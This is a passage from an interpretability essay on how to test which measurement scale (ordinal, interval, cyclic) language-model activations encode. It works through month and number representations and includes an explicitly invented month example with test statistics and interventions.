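Even the Llama result may come from differences between tasks. Tasks with two or four categories get high fit scores because a small number of labels is easy to fit, and these tasks also seem easier to answer. In the published results for these models, average accuracy is 68% on such tasks and 43% on the rest. Among the remaining 15 combinations of model and task, the rank correlation between fit and accuracy is only about 0.12.

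### Why "who came first" should fit a circle

Deciding which of two dates comes earlier in a year requires a linear order with a cut between December and January, which a circle lacks. Tiblias and colleagues explain the circle by the fact that the calendar repeats, but this is a property of the variable rather than of the question being asked.

The circle may have little to do with the question. The statistics of text can produce a circle of months without any task, and the model may copy it from the date to the end of the prompt. The accuracies fit this explanation. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had the best-fitting circle of all eight models, yet it chose the right person out of three only 36% of the time.

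A model could also hold a line alongside the circle and use only the line. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, found something similar when they asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two numbers. The model represented the numbers on a curve, but patching the activation along a single direction was enough to change its choice. Patching from a prompt with 60 and 10 into one with 3 and 10 made the model answer 3, because the patch transferred the fact that the first number was larger, not the number 60.

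The scores for dates are compatible with such a line. If the activations contained only a perfect circle, a line fitted to them would score about 1.34. In all seven models with bootstrapped scores, the line did better, at 1.45 to 2.40. The activations therefore contain more than a circle, but the additional structure could be a set of separate months rather than a linear order.

A circle alone can often give the right answer. The shorter way round the circle between two dates runs forward from the earlier to the later, unless it crosses the new year. For three dates drawn independently from the year, a rule based on this would be right about 58% of the time, including guesses when the dates are too spread out for it to apply. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 93%, which would require more than a circle if the questions used dates drawn this way. But in both sample questions that Tiblias and colleagues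 list for this task, the three dates fall within a month of each other, and the rule would rarely fail on such questions.

Questions about dates on either side of the new year would distinguish these explanations. If asked whether 10 February or 20 November comes first in the same year, a model should answer November if it goes the shorter way round the year, and February if it orders dates along a line.

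## How to verify which scale an activation pattern supports

Researchers have already run most of the experiments that can identify a scale, but on different models and variables. These experiments can be run in order on a single variable, with each one testing a relation that the earlier ones didn't. If a test fails, we can claim only the last scale that passed. The first tests examine only how the activations are arranged, and the later ones use interventions to test whether the network uses that arrangement.

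### Stating the claim first

Before looking at any fit, the researcher should name the variable, the layer, the position in the prompt and the task. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the activation at the last position holds the inputs to a calendar question just before the MLP in layer 18, and the answer just after it. Feucht and colleagues found this by training patches of one to eight dimensions at each of the 32 layers, a total of 256 combinations for each variable. A search like this is a good way to find a variable, but the scale tests then need prompts and values that were not used in the search.

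The claim should also name a relation among activations and a tolerance, such as "rotation in this plane, with steps equal to within 5 degrees". The tolerance should be set before seeing the results, because a tolerance chosen afterwards can be made loose enough for almost any claim to pass.

### Testing the arrangement

| Claim | Condition it must meet | Statistic | Control | The claim fails if |
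|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct values | different values have different activations | accuracy at identifying the value in new sentences | labels shuffled from prompt to prompt | two values are indistinguishable |
| Order | a > b if and only if e(a) ≻ e(b) | Kendall's tau, for values left out of the fit | the same fit with the values shuffled | left-out values are clearly out of order |
| Cyclic order | "going round from a, one meets b before c" holds for the same triples of values and activations | share of triples in the right order, in a plane chosen without labels | the same search with the values shuffled | a triple is clearly reversed |
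| Equal differences | a − b = c − d if and only if the same map takes e(b) to e(a) and e(d) to e(c) | error of a map fitted to some steps and applied to others | points in the right order with random spacing, and rival spacings such as a logarithmic one | the error exceeds the tolerance, or a rival spacing predicts better |
| Closure | P steps lead back to the start | distance from the start after P applications of the map | P − 1 and P + 1 applications | another number of steps comes closer |
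| Fixed zero and unit | φ(a ∘ b) = φ(a) + φ(b), up to whole turns on a circle | error of the network's own operation on new pairs | the same operation with all values shifted or rescaled | the altered values fit just as well |

Closure applies only to cyclic variables. For a quantity on a line, the researcher goes straight from equal differences to the zero and unit.

Kendall's tau is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the number of pairs. Stumme, Dürrschnabel and Hanika (2023), in *Towards Ordinal Data Science*, point out that such statistics are designed only for linear orders, so a circular order needs a count of triples instead. Twelve months form 220 triples. Swapping two neighbouring months reverses only the 10 triples that contain both, so 95% of the triples are still in the right order. The researcher should therefore report which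 triples fail as well as how many.

Shuffling the values shows how high a score the method can reach without any real structure. Correcting for this can change a conclusion. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that making networks wider or deeper can inflate scores for how similarly two networks represent the same items. After the scores were corrected using shuffled data, networks for different kinds of input still agreed on which items were neighbours, but not on the distances between neighbours.

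However, shuffling is too weak a control for equal differences. It destroys the order as well as the spacing, so any ordered encoding will score better than the shuffled data, no matter how uneven its steps are. The control has to keep the order and vary only the spacing.

Closure, meaning that the steps return to their starting point, doesn't show that the steps are equal, because the gaps around any ring add up to 360 degrees. The test is informative only if the same fitted map has to produce every step. If a linear map restores every activation after twelve applications, then in suitable coordinates it can only leave directions unchanged, reverse them, or rotate planes by multiples of 30 degrees. *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations* (2026) explains that the natural coordinates may be elliptical. An oval ring can therefore have equal steps even if the angles between its points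 are unequal.

The geometry of the activations alone can't determine where zero is, because if the researcher can refit c, "add, and subtract c" reproduces addition for any choice of zero. The test therefore has to use the operation the network itself performs, as it did when Llama's later layers read the result for "six months after August" as 14.

### Applying one step everywhere

The main causal test checks whether a single transformation means "plus one step" wherever it starts. For months, it would go as follows:

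1. Fit one map from the activation for each month to the activation for the next, using only the steps from January to July. Restrict the map to a few dimensions, since in the full space an affine map could fit almost anything.
2. Apply the map to the activations for July to December, in new prompts.
3. Let the network finish its computation, and check whether its answer moves by one month from every starting point.
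4. Repeat with the inverse map, with the map applied twice, with no change, and with a random displacement of the same length.

*Beyond the Readout* (2026) reports a test of this kind for numbers, using four conditions that combine two input modalities with two operations. The researchers aligned the activations from the four conditions, fitted a map for "plus one" in one condition, and applied it in the other three to numbers not used in the fit. With the map, all the tokens of the next number were among the model's five most likely choices in 88.7% of cases on average, compared with 75.8% without it.

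The improvement is real but modest, since the next number was usually already among the most likely. The map did not reliably make it the model's first choice, and repeated applications became less accurate as the shift grew. These results support roughly equal steps between nearby numbers, but not across the whole range. Small errors add up, so a step that is 5% too short leaves the activation half a unit behind after ten steps.

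*Transformation Laws in Neural Representations* lists four measures for such a map. Two compare the mapped activation with its target, one after a single change and the other after a chain of changes. The third, the *composition defect*, is the difference between applying two maps in turn and applying the single map for the combined change. The fourth is the error in the network's output. To test a representation of months, a researcher could fit separate maps for shifts of one, two and three months, then check whether applying the first two in turn matches the third. This check applies the joining condition for differences to activations.

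The map should also leave the rest of the activation unchanged. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) estimated how 256 activation values change when a running count goes up by one. It added this change to the observed activation instead of replacing it with a prediction, then tested whether the effect had the right sign and whether changes at two positions had roughly additive effects. The paper notes that such an edit may still alter more than the count.

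A successful shift might also work for only one form of prompt. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) distinguishes an intervention that has an effect, one whose effect recurs on a separate part of the data, and one whose effect stays the same when conditions such as the input format change. The first two do not establish the third, so a map for "one month later" should also work with new wordings.

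Even if every whole-step test succeeds, this doesn't show that the network uses equal steps, because a later layer that only detects the nearest month would pass too. Movements smaller than a whole step can distinguish these cases.

### Intermediate values

If the variable is continuous, steering halfway between two values should produce outputs that fit the value in between, not a mixture of outputs for the two ends. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) steered a language model whose predictions followed a normal distribution, moving the mean from 300 towards 700 with a target standard deviation of 100 throughout. When the steering followed the curve formed by the activations for different means, the predictions at 500 kept a standard deviation close to 100. When it followed a straight line, the mean reached 500 but the standard deviation became large.

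An equal mixture of the distributions centred on 300 and 700 would also have a mean of 500, but its standard deviation would be √(100² + 200²), or about 224. Checking only the average output would miss this difference, so the researcher has to predict the whole distribution. For weekdays, the corresponding prediction would be a time such as midnight.

### Permissible and impermissible changes

Researchers can also intervene by applying a scale's permissible transformations directly to the activations. Suppose a model is asked "Which is larger, 30 or 40?" and a researcher moves both numbers' activations along a magnitude direction. On an ordinal scale, widening the gap between them is permissible because it preserves their order, so the answer should stay the same. Swapping their positions is impermissible and should reverse the answer.

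Testing for an interval scale requires a question about differences, such as whether 10 and 20 or 50 and 70 are further apart. Moving all four activations by the same amount should not change the correct answer, 50 and 70. Squeezing their positions onto a logarithmic scale, which an interval scale doesn't permit, should change the answer to 10 and 20, because the ratio of 20 to 10 is larger than the ratio of 70 to 50. The two interventions should be equally large, and the logarithmic one should produce this specific wrong answer, because any large enough change can make a network fail.

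A network may fail after a permissible change even if its activations have the claimed scale. A thermostat set to turn off at 20 will malfunction if its thermometer switches to Fahrenheit, although the change of unit loses no information. Later layers may similarly rely on fixed reference points that the change alters. If the network's answers stay the same after the change, the computation probably depends only on relations that the change preserves.

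A network could also pass the ordinal test by recognising each number and looking up the order in a stored list. To check for this, the researcher could place both activations between those for the same two neighbouring whole numbers, one slightly ahead of the other, and then swap them. A list of whole numbers doesn't distinguish such points, so if the network's answer reverses after the swap, that would show that it uses their positions.

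### Exact axioms and noisy data

Measurement axioms allow no exceptions, but activations vary from sentence to sentence. Psychologists had the same problem with people, who may call one sound louder on Monday and the other louder on Tuesday. *A Probabilistic Theory of Extensive Measurement* (Falmagne) gives each comparison a probability, so "rod x is at least as long as rod y" holds with probability P(x, y). The paper gives representation theorems for two theories built on these probabilities.

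An older model, which Luce and Suppes trace to papers by L. L. Thurstone in 1927, connects such probabilities to distances. Each presentation of a stimulus produces a random value around that stimulus's average. If the values are normally distributed and independent with the same spread σ, then

P(b comes out above a) = Φ((μ_b − μ_a) / (σ√2)),

where μ_a and μ_b are the averages and Φ is the normal distribution function. Averages one σ apart give a probability of 76%. A researcher can apply this to positions along a direction in individual prompts. If 7 and 8 come out in the right order 76% of the time, and so do 20 and 21, the two steps are equal relative to the noise.

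The assumption of equal spread needs testing because noise can depend on the set of alternatives as well as on the stimulus. Luce and Suppes report that when people identified which of several stimuli they had heard or seen, the estimated spread was about three times as large with seven stimuli as with two.

One can also test for differences without assuming a normal distribution. Let P(a, b) now be the probability that a comes out above b. The *quadruple condition* is that

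if P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d), then P(a, c) ≥ P(b, d).

The quadruple condition tests whether P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d) implies P(a, c) ≥ P(b, d), where P(a, b) is the probability that the model judges a to be greater than b. The condition holds whenever this probability increases with the difference φ(a) − φ(b), where φ assigns a scale value to each input, because φ(a) − φ(b) ≥ φ(c) − φ(d) can be rearranged as φ(a) − φ(c) ≥ φ(b) − φ(d). Probabilities near 0 or 1 make the test uninformative, so it requires pairs of values close enough that the model sometimes confuses them. Passing the test is consistent with an interval scale for some φ, but φ could be the logarithm of the number rather than the number itself.

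*The exchangeable multinomial model as an approach to testing deterministic axioms* (Karabatsos, 2005) keeps the exact axiom and estimates how often responses obey it. Transitivity is the simplest example. Comparing three items in pairs, without ties, gives eight possible response patterns, two of which are circular and so violate transitivity. Random answers would therefore satisfy it 75% of the time, so a pass rate of 80% would be poor evidence of order.

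Suppose a model compares three quantities in each of 100 prompts, and 96 of the resulting patterns are transitive. With the standard prior that Karabatsos uses, the probability of a transitive pattern has a Beta(3, 1) distribution before the data and Beta(99, 5) afterwards. The odds that this probability is at least 0.95 rise from 0.17 to 1.44. The ratio of the later odds to the earlier odds, the *Bayes factor*, is about 8.7 in favour of the transitivity axiom at that tolerance.

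Pooling prompts can produce a violation of transitivity even when the order within each prompt is transitive. Suppose a third of the prompts produce the order a, b, c from largest to smallest, a third produce b, c, a, and a third produce c, a, b. In the pooled data, a ranks above b, b above c, and c above a, each two thirds of the time. A researcher should therefore check individual prompts before attributing a violation to the encoding.

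Positions along a single direction can't violate transitivity within one prompt, because they are already numbers. The axiom is a real test only for the comparisons that a network makes in its outputs. The same is true of *double cancellation*, a condition from conjoint measurement. Suppose a model judges which of two journeys takes longer, given the driving time (a, b or c) and the waiting time (x, y or z). If the two times contribute additively, then

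(a, x) ≿ (b, y) and (b, z) ≿ (c, x) together imply (a, z) ≿ (c, y).

Adding the two inequalities proves this, since b and x cancel. Karabatsos tests this condition in the same way as transitivity. The test doesn't require choosing a relation among activations, so it can provide independent evidence about how the network combines the two quantities.

### An invented example with months

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher claims that a model encodes months on a cyclic interval scale at the month's own position in layer 5, for questions such as "What month is four months after August?" The relation is rotation in the plane of the first two principal components, with a tolerance of 5 degrees per step. The centroids lie at the following angles, each with an independent standard error of 1 degree.

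| | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct | Nov | Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle | 0 | 22 | 45 | 80 | 118 | 155 | 180 | 202 | 235 | 275 | 312 | 340 |
| Step to next month | 22 | 23 | 35 | 38 | 37 | 25 | 22 | 33 | 40 | 37 | 28 | 20 |

*Distinct values.* A classifier identifies the month in 99% of new sentences, compared with 8% when the labels are shuffled. The claim passes.

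The claim of cyclic order passes, because all 220 triples of months are in the right order and noise is very unlikely to have produced this order. The closest neighbours, December and January, are 20 degrees apart, and the standard error of a step is √2, or about 1.4, degrees.

The test for equal differences compares the steps between consecutive months. The step from September to October is 20 degrees larger than the step from December to January. This comparison uses four centroids, so its standard error is 2 degrees, a tenth of the difference. Eight of the twelve steps fall outside the permitted range of 25 to 35 degrees.

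The claim also fails a held-out test. The six steps from January to July average 30 degrees, but a 30-degree rotation misses the other six steps by 8, 3, 10, 7, 2 and 10 degrees. The typical error is 7.4 degrees, whereas noise alone would produce about 1.4.

Shuffling the months as a control would give a typical error of about 100 degrees, so the fit looks excellent by comparison. If twelve points were placed at random on a circle and named in order, their steps would vary by about 28 degrees around an average of 30. The steps between the months vary by only 7 degrees, so they are much more even than chance would make them, but still not equal. A tolerance of 10 degrees would have let all of them pass.

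The researcher also checks whether the ring is an ellipse, since rescaling one axis could then even out the steps. All twelve centroids are between 9.8 and 10.2 units from the centre. In an ellipse with steps this uneven, those distances would vary much more, so rescaling can't make the steps even enough to support the claim.

If the months were equally spaced, repeating the fitted one-month rotation twelve times would return to the start (*closure*). A rotation fitted to the three steps from December to March is 21.7 degrees per month, so twelve turns make 260 degrees, 100 short of a full circle. A rotation fitted to the three steps from March to June is 36.7 degrees per month, so twelve turns overshoot the circle by 80 degrees.

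In the shift transfer test, the researcher rotates the activation for each month by 30 degrees. The model's answer moves forward by exactly one month from all twelve starting points. This doesn't contradict the failed spacing test, because a 30-degree turn always lands closest to the next month. From December, for example, it reaches 10 degrees, which is 10 degrees away from January and 12 degrees away from February.

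The researcher then rotates each activation by 15 degrees, half the step between evenly spaced months. The answer changes for January, February, June, July, November and December and stays the same for the other six. The months that change are exactly those less than 30 degrees from the next month, so a 15-degree turn takes them past the halfway point. If the later layers treated equal angles as equal times, the rotation would have the same effect from every month.

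In this example, the arrangement of the activations supports cyclic order, but the interventions support only a nominal scale for the network, because the later layers seem to pick the nearest of twelve positions.

### What remains undecided

Some variables have too few values for the tests to be decisive. Fitting a map to three of the seven weekday steps leaves only four to test it on, and the four seasons leave even fewer. More prompts reduce the noise in each centroid but don't add values.

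A network may also encode the same variable in several ways. Deleting one code may then have no effect because the network can use another, and changing only one may produce an activation with inconsistent parts. Suppose a researcher moves a number's position along a line but leaves its positions on circles unchanged. If the output doesn't change as predicted, the network may not use the line, or it may not be able to handle the inconsistency. Changing each code separately and then all of them together would help distinguish these explanations, but only for codes the researcher knows about.

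A later layer might read the activations nonlinearly. In the months example, it could have converted the uneven angles into evenly spaced dates, so that a turn of 15 degrees meant 15/22 of a month from January but 15/40 of a month from September. The failed spacing test therefore refutes only the claim that equal rotations represent equal differences, and the ring may still carry calendar time.

The procedure also can't choose which variable to test. The invented ring has its widest steps in spring and autumn and its narrowest near midsummer and midwinter. Equal distances along it might correspond to equal changes in the weather, so the same activations could fail as an encoding of the month but pass as an encoding of the season. A researcher can test both variables, preferably with inputs that separate them, such as months in the southern hemisphere, but has to come up with the candidates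 first.

### Measurement theory for AI test scores

Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes using measurement theory to interpret AI systems' test scores rather than their activations. The programme would combine representation theorems with psychometrics and with metrology, the science of standards and units. In one example, the objects are AI systems and the relation is "is at least as capable as". Perrier argues that knowing the scale type would make scores from different studies easier to compare and would show which risk-analysis tools apply to them.

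The same mistakes can occur in both areas. If one system solves 80 problems and another solves 40, the counts are on an absolute scale, but that doesn't make the first system twice as capable. The scores may not even rank the systems consistently across different sets of problems.

A researcher can move a network's activation by one supposed step and observe the effect on later layers. An evaluator has no comparable way to add one unit of capability to a system, so they have to look for equal steps in the pattern of results across systems and problems.
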